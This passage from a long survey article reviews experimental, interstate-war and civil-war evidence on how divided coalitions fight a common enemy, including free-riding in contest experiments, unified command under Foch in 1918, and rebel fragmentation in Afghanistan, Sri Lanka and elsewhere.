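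Sheremeta found the same pattern in every experiment on group size that he reviewed, although free-riding increased with size in some of them. In Rapoport and Bornstein (1989), three people competed with five, and each could contribute either everything or nothing. Members of the larger group contributed less, but the difference was too small to cancel their advantage in numbers.

An experiment with physical work gave similar results to these games with tokens. Erev and colleagues (1993) paid people to pick oranges and found that output was 35% higher when teams competed for a bonus. Output also tended to rise over time in the competing teams, whereas it fell among people who were paid individually or shared their team's earnings without competing.

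### Sum, best shot and weakest link

To compare aggregation rules, Sheremeta gave each group one strong member, who received 60 for a victory, and two weak members, who received 30 each. Best shot and weakest link both allow several equilibria, so the table below bases their predictions on the one that is best for the groups. The last column shows how strong each group would be if both groups had commanders who counted every member's gains.

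| Aggregation rule | Strong member's effort (predicted) | Each weak member's effort (predicted) | Group's strength (predicted) | Strength under one command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18.9 (15) | 10.8 (0) | 40.5 (15) | 30 |
| Best shot | 15.2 (15) | 4.7 (0) | 19.9 (15) | 30 |
| Weakest link | 7.7 (7.5) | 7.0 (7.5) | 4.8 (7.5) | 10 |

When members' efforts were added together, weak members contributed about 70% of the time, although their predicted contribution was zero. Under the best-shot rule, they contributed only 28% of the time and mostly left it to the strong member. Sheremeta suggests that the difference in prizes helped members coordinate by making it obvious who should contribute. In an earlier best-shot experiment with identical members, players spent four times the predicted amount.

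Hardly anyone free-rode under the weakest-link rule. Members contributed 7.2 units each on average, close to the prediction, but the lowest contribution in a group averaged only 4.8. A third of the effort was wasted because members did not match one another's contributions.

Groups reached 135% of their strength under one command (the last column) with the sum rule, 66% with best shot and 48% with weakest link. In theory, the weakest-link groups should have come closest to that strength, at 75%. The comparison favors divided groups, because real commanders would probably overspend too. If they overspent by 72%, as single players did in other experiments, the three figures would fall to roughly 78%, 39% and 28%.

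The loss under the weakest-link rule may be easy to reduce. The students in Sheremeta's experiment could not talk to each other. In later experiments where group members could communicate, most weakest-link groups reached a very high level of cooperation.

Sheremeta also matched groups whose members valued victory at 90, 15 and 15 against groups whose members valued it at 60, 30 and 30. Theory predicts that the group with the keenest member will win 60% of the time when each group's efforts are added together. It won only 41% of the time, because the moderately motivated members of the other group contributed more than expected. Luck probably exaggerated the gap, since the groups' average efforts imply a figure closer to 48%. The group with the keenest member won 56% of the time under best shot, where only the highest effort in each group counts, and 42% under the weakest link, where only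 the lowest counts. A coalition that pools its members' efforts may therefore depend less on its keenest member than the theory suggests.

### Punishment, talk and leaders

Abbink and colleagues also let members of four-person groups punish those who contributed too little. Groups spent about four times the equilibrium amount when punishment was not possible and up to nine times the equilibrium amount when it was, according to Sheremeta's review.

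Punishment thus more than made up for free-riding, but the members did not necessarily benefit. If victory is worth 100 to each of them, nine times the equilibrium amount is 225 per group, or about 56 per member. When both groups spend that much, each wins half the time, so a member wins 50 on average, about 6 less than they spent. However, Sääksvuori and colleagues (2011) found that groups that could punish free-riders outperformed opposing groups that could not.

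Communication similarly helps a group act like a single player, but if both sides become better organised, they mostly waste more on fighting each other. In experiments by Cason and colleagues (2015), groups consistently chose to communicate even though this lowered their earnings. If a divided side faces a unified one, as with nine players against one, better organisation should help the divided side catch up.

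A leader may be able to influence a group's effort without the power to command it. In Eisenkopf (2014), leaders recommended how much members should contribute, and members adjusted their effort accordingly, especially when the leader received a fixed payment and had nothing to gain from the outcome.

### Two allies against one

Experiments with groups on both sides can't show directly how a divided side does against a unified one. Ke and colleagues tested this by having two allies, A and B, compete with a single player, C, for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. If the allies won, they split the prize equally in one version and had to fight each other for it in another. Each of these versions had 72 participants, who played 12 rounds with changing partners. The table shows average efforts in the last six rounds, with the predictions in brackets, and the chance of winning that these efforts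 imply.

| What happens if the allies win | Effort of A and B together | C's effort | Chance that the allies win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 148 (50) | 137 (100) | 52% (33%) |
| Fight over the spoils | 134 (18) | 165 (72) | 45% (20%) |

When two allies split the prize equally and decided separately how much to spend, together they slightly outspent their opponent, although theory predicts they would spend half as much. They won about 50% of the time, the rate the theory predicts for an alliance under one command.

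In theory, the prospect of a later fight should have cut the allies' effort by almost two-thirds. It fell by about 9%, which was not statistically significant, although the margin of error includes a drop of about a third. C spent more when the allies were going to fight each other, and this accounted for most of the decline in the allies' chance of winning, but the increase in C's spending was only weakly significant. In a questionnaire, 48% of the allies who expected a later fight admitted trying to free-ride on their partner, compared with about a third of those who would split the prize.

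Any solidarity between the allies did not last once they had defeated their enemy. In the fight over the spoils, former allies spent about 171 tokens each, while strangers in an otherwise identical contest spent about 180. Theory predicts 112.5 for both. The similarity could hide some restraint by former allies, because people who love to fight are more likely to be on a winning side. More former allies than strangers said they had tried to keep their effort low for the benefit of both players (37.5% against 16.7%), but many former allies chose the highest effort allowed.

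### When victorious allies can choose peace

Allies in real wars are rarely forced to fight each other afterwards. In a second experiment, reported in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let the winning allies each vote either to split the prize or to compete for all of it. If only one wanted to compete, both had to do so 90% of the time.

When peace meant an equal split of the prize, the allies fought each other in 24% of victorious alliances. The figure rose to 54.5% when peace meant that one ally, chosen at random after the victory, would get 70% and the other 30%. The 30% share was worth 135 tokens. Fighting gave each ally an even chance of winning 450 tokens, or 225 on average, but each spent about 165 on the fight, which left about 60. Many disadvantaged allies were evidently willing to earn less to avoid an unequal peace.

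The allies anticipated this. Each spent about 17 fewer tokens against the common enemy than in the equal-split version, where each spent an estimated 54. The difference is statistically significant. Ke and colleagues say it confirms their first experiment, although that one found no significant drop. Together, the two experiments suggest that the prospect of a quarrel can weaken an alliance, but by much less than the theory predicts.

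Peace was also less likely when the allies had made unequal efforts. For every 50 tokens by which an ally had outspent its partner against the enemy, it was about 5 percentage points more likely to choose to fight. The allies also fought harder the more their efforts had differed. Free-riding during a war may therefore lead to conflict between allies afterwards, even if they win.

Promises did not reduce fighting between victorious allies. In one version of the experiment, allies had to announce before the war whether they intended to split the prize or fight over it, but they could change their minds later at no cost. Nearly 89% announced a split, yet 25.4% of victorious alliances still ended in a fight, about the same as without announcements. The journal version, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), also concludes that non-binding declarations do not make a peaceful settlement more likely.

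Players whose partner announced an intention to fight spent about 31 tokens less against the common enemy. Allies apparently took such threats seriously but gave little weight to a promise of peace that almost everyone made.

### Chosen and imposed alliances

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter assigned players to sides. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, let two of three players vote on whether to form an alliance or fight alone, and compared the results with rounds in which the computer decided. If the two votes differed, whether the players formed an alliance was decided at random. The prize was again 450 tokens, and allies split it equally.

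Strongly motivated players tended to vote against alliances, yet allies spent more when the alliance came from a vote (62.9 tokens each) than when it was imposed (51.9). Part of this increase came from players who had voted against the alliance but ended up in it. They spent 87.4 tokens on average, perhaps because they expected little from a partner who had wanted to join forces. Allies who had both voted for the alliance spent 59.4 each.

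Alliances formed by a vote spent more than imposed ones but won only slightly more often, 48.2% of the time compared with 47.3%, because the single player also spent more. Each ally's average earnings fell from 46.8 to 40.4 tokens.

The experiment also offers a practical answer to the alliance formation puzzle: an alliance was worth joining because it kept its members from spending so much. In theory, a player should net 50 tokens whether it allies or fights alone. But players assigned by the computer to fight alone spent 136 each instead of the predicted 100, which left them with only about 14 if each won a third of the time.

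As in the theory, this restraint also helped the common enemy, a single player. That player lost to an imposed alliance only 47% of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time if three similar players all fight alone. A coalition that cares mainly about defeating its enemy could therefore do worse by allying, even though its members earn more.

### Why people spend so much

Whether the high efforts would carry over to real conflicts depends on what causes them. Chowdhury and colleagues list several possible causes, including the joy of winning, mistakes and a wish to earn more than others. Risk aversion can't explain the high efforts, since 76% of the students in Sheremeta's experiment were risk-averse, which should have made them spend less. Sheremeta also mentions that players receive free tokens every round, which may feel like somebody else's money.

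Mistakes must account for some of the excess, because when theory predicts that a player will contribute nothing, every mistake counts as overspending. Experience also reduces overspending, as Sheremeta's strong players spent about the predicted amount in the last 15 rounds under the sum rule. But mistakes alone should also have raised effort under the weakest-link rule, where players with the same 60 tokens contributed close to the predicted 7.5 units.

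The joy of winning has a similar difficulty, since it should raise effort under every rule. It also does not explain why groups exceed the predicted effort by so much more than single players do. Sheremeta considers group loyalty the most likely reason. Loyalty would fit the difference between rules, because each extra token visibly helps the group under the sum but usually does nothing under the weakest link unless others also give more. It would also fit the greater effort in alliances that both members wanted. However, the difference between rules could also arise if players learn to avoid obvious waste, so the evidence for loyalty is suggestive at best.

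If loyalty is the main cause, it matters whether coalition members see themselves as one group. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, a 2016 experiment found that a real shared identity affected how conflicts began and how intense they became, while one created in the laboratory did not. Rival governments with a common enemy might share neither kind of identity. Former allies also turned on each other in Ke and colleagues' first experiment, which suggests that any loyalty created by fighting side by side is weak.

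### Small stakes and small groups

When Ke and colleagues doubled the prize to €20, efforts roughly doubled too, so allies and opponents kept about the same odds of winning. This is some evidence against the idea that people overspend only because the stakes are trivial. But participants receive enough money at the start to cover their losses, and nobody has to choose between the group's survival and their own.

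Real stakes could raise or lower effort. A government may calculate more carefully than a student spending free tokens, which would bring its effort closer to the pessimistic predictions. But if every member's survival depends on victory, careful calculation can lead to full effort, as it did for the nine members with 10 units each.

The groups were also small, usually with two to six members. Adding members could make free-riding easier to hide. Under the weakest-link rule, a larger group would also be more likely to include someone who contributes very little, so a coalition of a hundred could waste much more than the third that Sheremeta's groups of three wasted. Larger groups did beat smaller ones, so numbers help at this scale, but we can't tell from these results at what size the gains would stop.

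In most of these contests, the opponent also can't bribe one ally, attack the members one at a time or conceal that a contest has begun. The members know the rules and the prize, and the computer adds up their contributions without delay. The experiments therefore mainly test whether people are willing to contribute, and the results on that are much more encouraging than the theory. They hardly test whether a large coalition could get its contributions to the right place in time.

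## Coalitions against single states in interstate wars

Records of interstate wars show how coalitions perform when the stakes are far higher than in experiments with students. They help answer two questions that are easy to confuse: whether coalitions win more often than states fighting alone, and whether they win as often as a single state with the same total resources would. For example, a coalition with three times its opponent's resources might win 60% of its wars. That would be more than the 50% expected of a single state with even odds, but less than the 75% that the ratio form predicts at m = 1.

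### How often coalitions win

Coalitions seem to win more often. Daniel Morey's *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars* (2016) reports this for wars between 1816 and 2007. In *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) found the same in individual battles, using data on 492 major battles from 62 interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. Forces from different states or armed groups fought together on 228 of the 984 sides. These coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while forces without partners won 45%.

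Coalitions won nearly 60% of the time if at least two of their members had recently fought a major battle together, but only 40% if not, a worse record than that of forces without partners. Experienced coalitions won more often whether or not they outnumbered the enemy, although experience made no difference for coalitions that included American forces or consisted only of democracies. Partners probably learn to work together, but those who lose their first battle badly may never fight a second, so some of the gap could come from weak coalitions dropping out.

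In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss studied wars and lesser military disputes between 1816 and 2000 and found that states with more partners were more likely to win. In one version of their model, a state with an even chance of winning a war alone would win 57% of the time with one partner and 70% with eight, though this estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Across all disputes, where the estimate is much more precise, the figures are 60% and 78%.

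Graham and colleagues wanted to explain why democracies tend to win their wars. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam had credited careful choice of wars and soldiers who show more initiative. Ajin Choi's 2004 study of wars between 1816 and 1992 instead credited the quality of democratic partners. Graham and colleagues argue that democracies win because they have more partners. In the Korean War, 22 states fought on the American side, and 16 of them were democracies. Once they account for coalition size, most of the apparent advantage of democracy disappears.

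They also doubt that states especially seek out democracies as partners. In a given year, the chance of being allied was 9.4% for two democracies and 7.7% for two autocracies, but only 3% for a democracy and an autocracy. If everyone preferred democratic partners, mixed pairs should be allied more often than pairs of autocracies. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, goes further and argues that regime type hardly matters for winning. *Better Together or Alone* (2018) suggests that only non-democracies fight better in a coalition, because democracies already fight well and tend to build coalitions that are too large.

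### Whether partners' resources count in full

A coalition can win more often than a single state and still waste much of its resources. The most direct evidence comes from models in Graham and colleagues' appendix that separate a state's own resources from its partners'. Resources are measured by an index of each country's share of the world's population, industry and military strength. If partners' resources were as useful as a state's own, the two would have the same coefficient.

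In wars, the coefficient is 5.2 for a state's own resources and 1.2 for its partners', so partners' resources appear to count for less than a quarter as much. But this estimate is very imprecise, and the data are consistent with partners' resources counting for anything from nothing to about 60% as much as a state's own. Across all disputes, partners' resources count for slightly more than a state's own (2.4 against 1.9). Most of these disputes never became wars, and a powerful partner may scare an opponent into backing down even if the partner would have sent few troops.

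Even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of poor coordination. The index counts all of a partner's resources, including those it needs elsewhere or can't move to a distant war. A country that sends one battalion adds its whole economy to the coalition's measured strength. Free-riding, distance and limited interest in the outcome would all make partners look less useful.

*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) tries to account for effort directly. It argues that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because members free-ride and compete with one another. Its model uses data on how disputes escalate and end to estimate how effective each country's forces are. Demographic and economic characteristics matter most, and regime type matters less. The model can also simulate disputes with different participants, for example to test whether the United States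 could have made a substantial difference by entering either world war earlier, even if its allies had then done less. The results depend on whether the model describes free-riding correctly.

Wolford takes a more favourable view in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, that coalitions are often more than the sum of their parts and only sometimes less. The historical data therefore do not settle whether coalitions typically win as often as their resources predict, though they are more informative about which coalitions do well.

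### Does a single commander help?

Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, tested whether coalitions win more often when their members give up control of their forces. He used 188 warring sides from interstate wars since 1816 and divided the world wars and a few others into separate conflicts. States that fought the same enemy without a joint plan did not count as a coalition. He sorted coalitions into three types. Under independent commands, the members agree on a plan and each carries out its own part. Under a joint command, a committee of commanders directs the war. Under a unified command, one person can give orders to all the forces.

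His model accounts for who started the war, the ratio of the two sides' resources, the number of states on a side and how many of them are democracies. It predicts a 21% chance of victory without a coalition, 33% with independent commands, 49% with a joint command and 63% with a unified one. Draws count as failures to win.

These figures hold the number of states fixed, so they do not directly compare a coalition with a single state. In Morey's estimates, each additional state multiplies a side's odds of victory by 0.63 if it is not a democracy and by 1.38 if it is. The table applies his coefficients to sides that did not start the war and contain no democracies, and assumes that each member has the same resources as the opponent. A single state in this position has a 20% chance of winning.

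| Command | Two allied states | Five allied states |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 9% |
| Joint | 39% | 16% |
| Unified | 56% | 28% |

Two states gain little from an alliance if each runs its own war, but much more if they have a unified command. The right-hand column is hard to believe, because five states with five times the opponent's resources should not do worse than one state with equal resources. The same coefficients would also give five democracies under a unified command a 95% chance of winning. Morey's data contain few large coalitions, so the estimates for them are unreliable. The effect of resources is also suspiciously small and not statistically significant. Doubling a side's resources from equality raises its odds of winning by only 7%. This may be partly because Morey uses the plain ratio of resources, in which going from a tenth of the opponent's resources to equality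 counts for far less than going from equality to ten times as much.

The evidence for unified command is also thinner than the steady rise from 21% to 63% suggests. None of the three steps in that rise is statistically significant by itself. Only the difference between unified command and no coalition is clearly significant; the difference between unified and independent commands is borderline (p ≈ 0.09). Only three of the roughly 30 coalitions Morey lists had independent commands: the Balkan states in 1912 and the Arab states in 1948 and 1973. The model assumes that every step up in command has the same effect on the odds. When Morey dropped this assumption, the advantage of unified command remained, but the estimates for the other two types fell and became less certain.

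With so few cases, individual judgements matter. Morey classifies almost every coalition by the most unified command it ever had. He describes the coalition that fought the Boxer Rebellion in China as having a committee of all its members, but lists it under unified command, probably because a German field marshal eventually took overall command. The field marshal reached Beijing only after the coalition had captured it. Morey published a later version of the study as *Centralized command and coalition victory* (2020).

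*Organizing for performance* argues that a coalition's effectiveness depends on how well its command structure suits its partners' resources. Mahoney (2023), in *How Friends Fight*, warns that a unified command may win battles without creating the political conditions for success.

### Why partners get in each other's way

A committee of commanders takes time to decide, and may choose a plan nobody strongly dislikes instead of the best one. Morey gives the example of the Crimean War in the 1850s, when the allies shared command and had to negotiate before every move. Patricia Weitsman's *Waging War* (2013) finds a similar problem in permanent alliances, whose rules for consultation can slow decisions. The leading state in a temporary coalition has more freedom, but the members may have had less practice working together.

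Partners also want different things. In 1859 France and Piedmont fought Austria together, but France feared a strong Italy and made peace before Piedmont had achieved all its goals. Some leaders worry more about enemies at home. During the War of the Pacific, which Bolivia and Peru fought against Chile from 1879, the Bolivian president withdrew his best troops because he feared a coup if he lost them. Weitsman's earlier book, *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), links cohesion to the balance between the threat allies pose to one another and the threat from outside. Among the Axis armies in Russia, a Hungarian commander once threatened to turn his troops on a Romanian unit that had moved behind them. According to Morey, Germany had to keep the Hungarian and Romanian armies apart, but both could work with Germany.

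Even willing partners may have equipment, training or languages that do not fit together. In the First World War the British and French had too few people who spoke both languages, which slowed communication. In 1866 soldiers fired on allied cavalry from Hesse-Cassel because its uniforms looked like Prussian ones.

Finally, allies may demand limits on the scale of an operation in return for taking part, as the Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (2014) explains. These limits weaken the coalition's threat, which Wolford argues can make war either more or less likely, depending on the opponent. During NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbia, one American general commanded the whole force, but many European governments barred their pilots from missions that were likely to kill civilians. Even under a formally unified command, then, some forces may refuse some of the most important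 tasks.

### The Allied command of 1918

The best-known example of a coalition adopting a single commander is the alliance against Germany on the Western Front. Britain and France had fought there since August 1914 without one. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, told the commander of the British force, Sir John French, that he would never come under an Allied general's orders. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, thought he had authority over all the troops in the theatre. The dispute over command delayed the counter-attack on the Marne that September. Once it began, the two armies worked well together because Sir John agreed to follow Joffre's lead for that battle. He then resumed his independence, and in October the allies settled on two commanders working side by side. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer think this compromise helped at the First Battle of Ypres, where British and French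 units were so mixed that neither ally could issue orders without the other's consent.

Later attempts at closer control failed. In early 1917 the British government put its army under the French general Robert Nivelle for one offensive, which went so badly that it discredited unified command. That November the allies set up a Supreme War Council, and early in 1918 it planned a common reserve under a board led by the French general Ferdinand Foch. But the British and French commanders, Douglas Haig and Philippe Pétain, would not hand over the divisions and relied instead on a private promise to help each other.

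Germany attacked the British on 21 March 1918, close to where the British line met the French. Within days Haig feared that Pétain would fall back to protect Paris, while the British had to protect the Channel ports. A gap between the two armies would have let the Germans deal with each separately, as Napoleon had done to Blücher's corps in 1814. On 26 March, at Doullens, the British and French governments gave Foch the task of coordinating their armies. On 3 April, at Beauvais, they and the Americans gave him strategic direction of the war on the Western Front. National commanders kept control of tactics and could appeal to their own governments if they thought Foch's orders endangered their army.

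Foch could now treat the reserves as a common pool. He insisted on holding Amiens, the railway centre that connected the two armies. From July, he arranged a series of attacks along the front that gave the Germans little time to move troops from one threatened place to another. Because of the crisis, the American commander, John Pershing, also agreed to let his divisions fight under British and French generals, on condition that they return to American command as soon as possible. Morey concludes that the benefits of unified command soon became clear.

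The timing makes this hard to establish. The German offensive stopped on 5 April, only two days after Beauvais. By then the attackers had lost around 240,000 men and moved too far ahead of their guns and supplies. An army that has advanced this far often has to stop, no matter who commands the defenders. The allies also adopted unified command at their worst moment, after which their position would probably have improved anyway.

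Unified command did not prevent the next disaster, and it meant that a single commander's mistake could affect every army at once. On 27 May the Germans broke through on the Aisne and reached the Marne within a few days, partly because Foch had expected an attack further north and kept many of his reserves there.

Much else changed in the months before the victory. The number of American troops in France rose from about 300,000 in March to nearly two million in November, while Germany could not replace its losses. The blockade had weakened Germany, and the allies had more tanks and better methods of attack. Foch's authority was also limited. When Haig refused to continue the attack near Amiens in August, Foch gave way, so the success that followed depended partly on persuasion as well as command. Germany lost despite having a single high command on the Western Front throughout the war.

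Foch's appointment probably reduced the danger of a split in March and made the later attacks more effective. But nobody can say whether, without him, Haig and Pétain would have won a few months later or lost Amiens first, given the same reinforcements and a working promise to support each other.

### Which way selection runs

The way coalitions form can make them look better or worse than they are. States have most reason to look for partners when they face a dangerous enemy. Suppose states fight alone when they have a 60% chance of winning, and find partners when they would have only a 30% chance alone. If partners raise that chance to 50%, coalitions will win less often than single states, even though having partners improves their chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

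Opportunism has the opposite effect. If states join wars that one side is already likely to win, coalitions will have a better record even when the latecomers contribute nothing. Both kinds of selection probably occur, and a list of victories and defeats cannot show which is stronger.

Controlling for the two sides' resources solves only part of the problem, because governments also consider things that a resource index leaves out, such as morale or the quality of the enemy's generals. Morey's 2016 study reports that the advantage of coalitions survives controls for selection and for the possibility that expected victory attracts partners. Graham and colleagues estimate the number of partners and the outcome together, which allows unmeasured factors to affect both. In the version where each additional partner counts for less than the one before, the unmeasured factors that attract partners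 are associated with a lower chance of winning, which fits the idea that coalitions form for hard wars. Correcting for this raises the estimated effect of the first partner. A state with an even chance of winning alone would win 65% of the time with one partner, instead of the 57% estimated without the correction.

But the link between the unmeasured factors depends on how they measure the coalition. It disappears when every partner counts equally, and is slightly reversed when they use the partners' resources. Their method also lacks a factor that affects how many partners a state has but not whether it wins, so the correction depends heavily on the mathematical form of the model. They also analysed states that joined a conflict later separately from the original participants, and report that their additional tests as a whole support the link between coalition size and victory.

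Coalitions also look weaker than they are because lists of wars leave out the opponents that coalitions deterred. Graham and colleagues reduce this bias by studying disputes as well as wars, and *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* does so by modelling escalation and outcome together.

The choice of command structure also creates a selection problem. Coalitions often accept a single commander only when they are close to defeat, which would make unified command look less effective than it is. But a coalition that collapses in the first month never gets the chance to adopt one, which would make unified command look more effective. Classifying coalitions by their most unified moment makes this second bias worse. Morey classifies the Western allies of the First World War as a winning coalition with unified command, although Foch held his post for less than eight of the war's 51 months,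 so the 43 months in which they avoided defeat without him also count in favour of unity.

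## Divided rebel movements in civil wars

Morey had only about 30 coalitions of states to compare, but civil wars offer many more cases in which several groups face one organised opponent. David Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* analyses more than 200 civil wars since World War II. Longoni (2021) notes in a doctoral thesis that armed oppositions are now more likely to consist of loosely connected or competing groups than of a single bloc. Such groups share an enemy, decide separately how hard to fight it, and often expect to compete for power if they win.

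Civil wars still resemble the nine-against-one case only loosely. A government usually starts out stronger than all the rebels combined, so even a united movement would often lose. Rebels can sometimes survive defeat by accepting an amnesty, which makes a separate peace more tempting than it would be in a war of survival.

The rebels can also be the more united side. In *A Plague of Initials*, Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour (2012) describe the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian region of Azerbaijan, where as many as fifty Armenian paramilitary groups initially fought. In late 1992 a State Defence Committee began to absorb them into one army. Azerbaijan's rival factions never united in a similar way, and the Armenians were ahead when a ceasefire held in 1994.

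### Three ways to be divided

Bakke and colleagues define fragmentation by the number of organisations in a movement, the strength of the institutions that bind them, and the distribution of power among them. An organisation counts as separate if it has its own leadership, obeys no higher command and makes demands on behalf of the whole group. Institutions are strong if they include most of the organisations and can constrain them. Power is concentrated if one organisation dominates the rest.

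Counting the organisations in a movement can therefore mislead. Ten organisations that obey a joint command may act almost as one, while two equal rivals with no common institution may spend most of their time fighting each other. Most statistical studies still rely on counts because institutions and power are much harder to measure.

### How long wars last

In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham counts "veto players", the actors who must approve a settlement before a war can end. A war between a government and one rebel group has two veto players. If the government faces three rebel groups that can each keep the war going, there are four.

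He gives several reasons why more veto players should make wars longer. Fewer agreements satisfy everyone. Suppose a government would give up at most 60 for peace and each of two rebel groups demands 25. The government can satisfy both, but if one group splits and each half demands 25, no deal is possible. With more veto players, each also knows less about what the others would accept, and has reason to hold out so that it can sign last and get better terms.

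Monthly data on the parties to civil wars support the argument. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (2012), a chapter of Cunningham's book, reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. The average length rises by a smaller factor. For example, if wars end at a constant rate and 5% of those with two veto players last thirteen years, those wars average 4.3 years. If 20% of wars with four veto players last that long, they average 8.1 years, which is less than twice as long.

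Some of the extra actors in civil wars are foreign states. In *Blocking Resolution* (2010), Cunningham found that civil wars last substantially longer when outside states intervene with goals of their own, and that intervention in general has a much smaller effect.

*Strategic rebels* (2020) uses a model in which each rebel group's decision to keep fighting depends on the others, and finds that the groups prolong one another's wars. A group that disarms first loses its power to bargain, block a deal it dislikes and protect its supporters, so each stays armed as long as the others do. The model could also have shown the opposite effect, since a group that free-rides on others' fighting might stop early.

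The effect of division may depend on which side splits. Findley and Rudloff simulated civil wars on a computer and found that fragmentation did not always lengthen them. Wars were often shorter when the weaker side tended to split, presumably because its factions were easier to defeat.

A long war is an ambiguous result for the rebels. It may mean that they are too divided to win or make peace, but it also means that the government has failed to defeat them.

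### Who wins

Akcinaroglu (2012), in *Rebel Interdependencies and Civil War Outcomes*, studied how civil wars ended between 1946 and 2008. Rebels were better able to avoid defeat and keep fighting when the government had to confront many groups at once. Alliances among rebels, the combined strength of a group's allies, and the credibility and durability of the alliances also affected the outcome. *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors*, by Popovic, reports that Akcinaroglu found such cooperation in fewer than half of civil conflicts since World War II.

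The finding in *Rebel Interdependencies and Civil War Outcomes* about the number of rebel groups remains unchecked. According to FORRT's atlas of replication attempts, researchers tried to reproduce the analysis but could not, because the data file lacked the number of groups. Their failure does not refute the result, which concerns survival more than victory.

*Rebel Power* (2017), by the political scientist Peter Krause, compares 44 campaigns by the Palestinian, Zionist, Algerian and Irish national movements. He argues that movements with one dominant group are the most likely to win a state. The dominant group pursues victory because it expects to govern afterward. Weaker groups may prefer to delay victory until they have improved their own position, and may use violence that provokes the enemy or wrecks negotiations. On this view, an alliance of several strong groups does worse than a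 movement with one dominant group, even if the allies cooperate for a time.

The contest model shows roughly how division can lower a rebel movement's chance of winning. Suppose that independence is worth 100 to every group and control of the new government is worth another 100 to the group that gets it. A dominant group that is sure to govern values victory at 200. With linear costs and an opponent who values victory at 100, the movement wins 67% of the time. If four equal groups each have a one in four chance of governing, each values victory at 125, and the movement's chance falls to 56%. The 56% figure doesn't account for any effort the groups put into fighting one another for office.

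Dominance can also result from success. In Kosovo, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) overtook a pacifist party within a year of launching its insurgency in 1997. Its lead grew when it gained access to arms depots in Albania and again when NATO intervened in 1999. The intervention helped the movement fight Serbia and also strengthened the KLA against its rivals, so the KLA's dominance can't fully explain the movement's success.

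### Settlements and the peace afterwards

Division within a movement can make civil war more likely to start. Kathleen Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, followed movements seeking self-determination year by year. The more divided movements were much more likely to enter a civil war, and to be in one in any given year. She argues that a government facing several factions can't easily tell what would satisfy them, and that an agreement with one faction may not bind the others.

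Agreements are also less durable. David Cunningham's book links more veto players to shorter peace after the war, more casualties during it and a higher risk of genocide. Rudloff and Findley (2016), in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, trace part of the risk of renewed war to splits during the fighting. Splinter groups can act as spoilers by restarting a war that the main parties have agreed to end.

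### When rebels fight each other

Kathleen Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, counted the factions in a sample of self-determination movements from 1960 to 2008. Movements with more competing factions had more violence against the state, more fighting between factions and more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group. When one faction took up arms, others became more likely to follow, because each wanted to stay relevant. Rivalry can increase effort against the common enemy, as in Niou and Zeigler's model of two allies who arm against each other, but the factions also use some of that effort against each other and their own civilians.

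Bakke and colleagues expect the danger of infighting to depend on how a movement is divided. They chose the cases below to illustrate their predictions, not to test them.

| Type of movement | Expected risk of infighting | Expected form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many equal groups, weak institutions | Very high | Widespread, small and indecisive clashes | Darfur after 2005 |
| Few equal groups, weak institutions | Lower | Draws in the whole movement if it starts | Darfur from 2003 |
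| Many equal groups, strong institutions | Lower | Newcomers or groups that leave challenge the rest | Chechnya, 1990–91 |
| Many groups, one dominant | Lower | Local but decisive, between the dominant group and chosen rivals | Tamils in Sri Lanka from the late 1980s |

A rebel movement can become united by killing its own members and still depend on one commander's loyalty, as happened in Sri Lanka. From 1986 the Tamil Tigers set out to destroy the other Tamil organisations, including former allies, and by the end of the decade they had beaten or weakened all of them. Infighting then fell, but it rose again when Colonel Karuna, a Tiger commander in the east, broke away with part of the organisation's forces. The Tigers lost the east in 2007 and the war in 2009.

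Chechen nationalists united to fight Russia but were divided before and after the war. They were fighting among themselves by 1993, and came together under their president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, when Russia invaded in December 1994. After the war ended in 1996, former comrades ran against one another for president, and the losers soon turned against the winner. In experiments by Ke and colleagues, former allies likewise fought each other about as hard as strangers did.

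Even a threat of extermination may unite people too late. In occupied Poland, Jewish parties that had competed before the war formed separate resistance organisations. According to Bakke and colleagues, the certainty that everyone would die made cooperation possible, but by then, in late 1942, the Germans had already deported most of the community. The two main organisations fought together in the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943, which had no prospect of military success.

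### Joining the winners: Afghanistan and Bosnia

Fotini Christia, a political scientist, argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that armed groups want to be on the winning side with as few partners as possible, so that each gets a larger share of power afterwards. This applies Riker's size principle to these groups. Since nobody can enforce promises after victory, a weak group also has to fear a strong partner. Christia therefore expects groups to change sides as the balance of power shifts, and to justify their new alliances later on religious or ethnic grounds.

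Afghanistan fits much of this. When the communist government fell in April 1992, the mostly Tajik forces of Ahmad Shah Massoud, the mostly Uzbek militia of Abdul Rashid Dostum and the main Hazara party were allied against Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a Pashtun. By the end of the year the Hazara party was moving towards Hekmatyar, and in January 1994 Dostum joined him too. After the Taliban took Kabul in 1996, Massoud, Dostum and the Hazaras allied again. These moves are hard to explain by ethnic or religious loyalty.

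The last alliance was less clearly a winning one. The Taliban held most of Afghanistan by 1998, yet what remained of the coalition fought on until the United States intervened in 2001. Perhaps its leaders feared that the Taliban would not share power or spare them, and this fear outweighed their wish to join the winning side.

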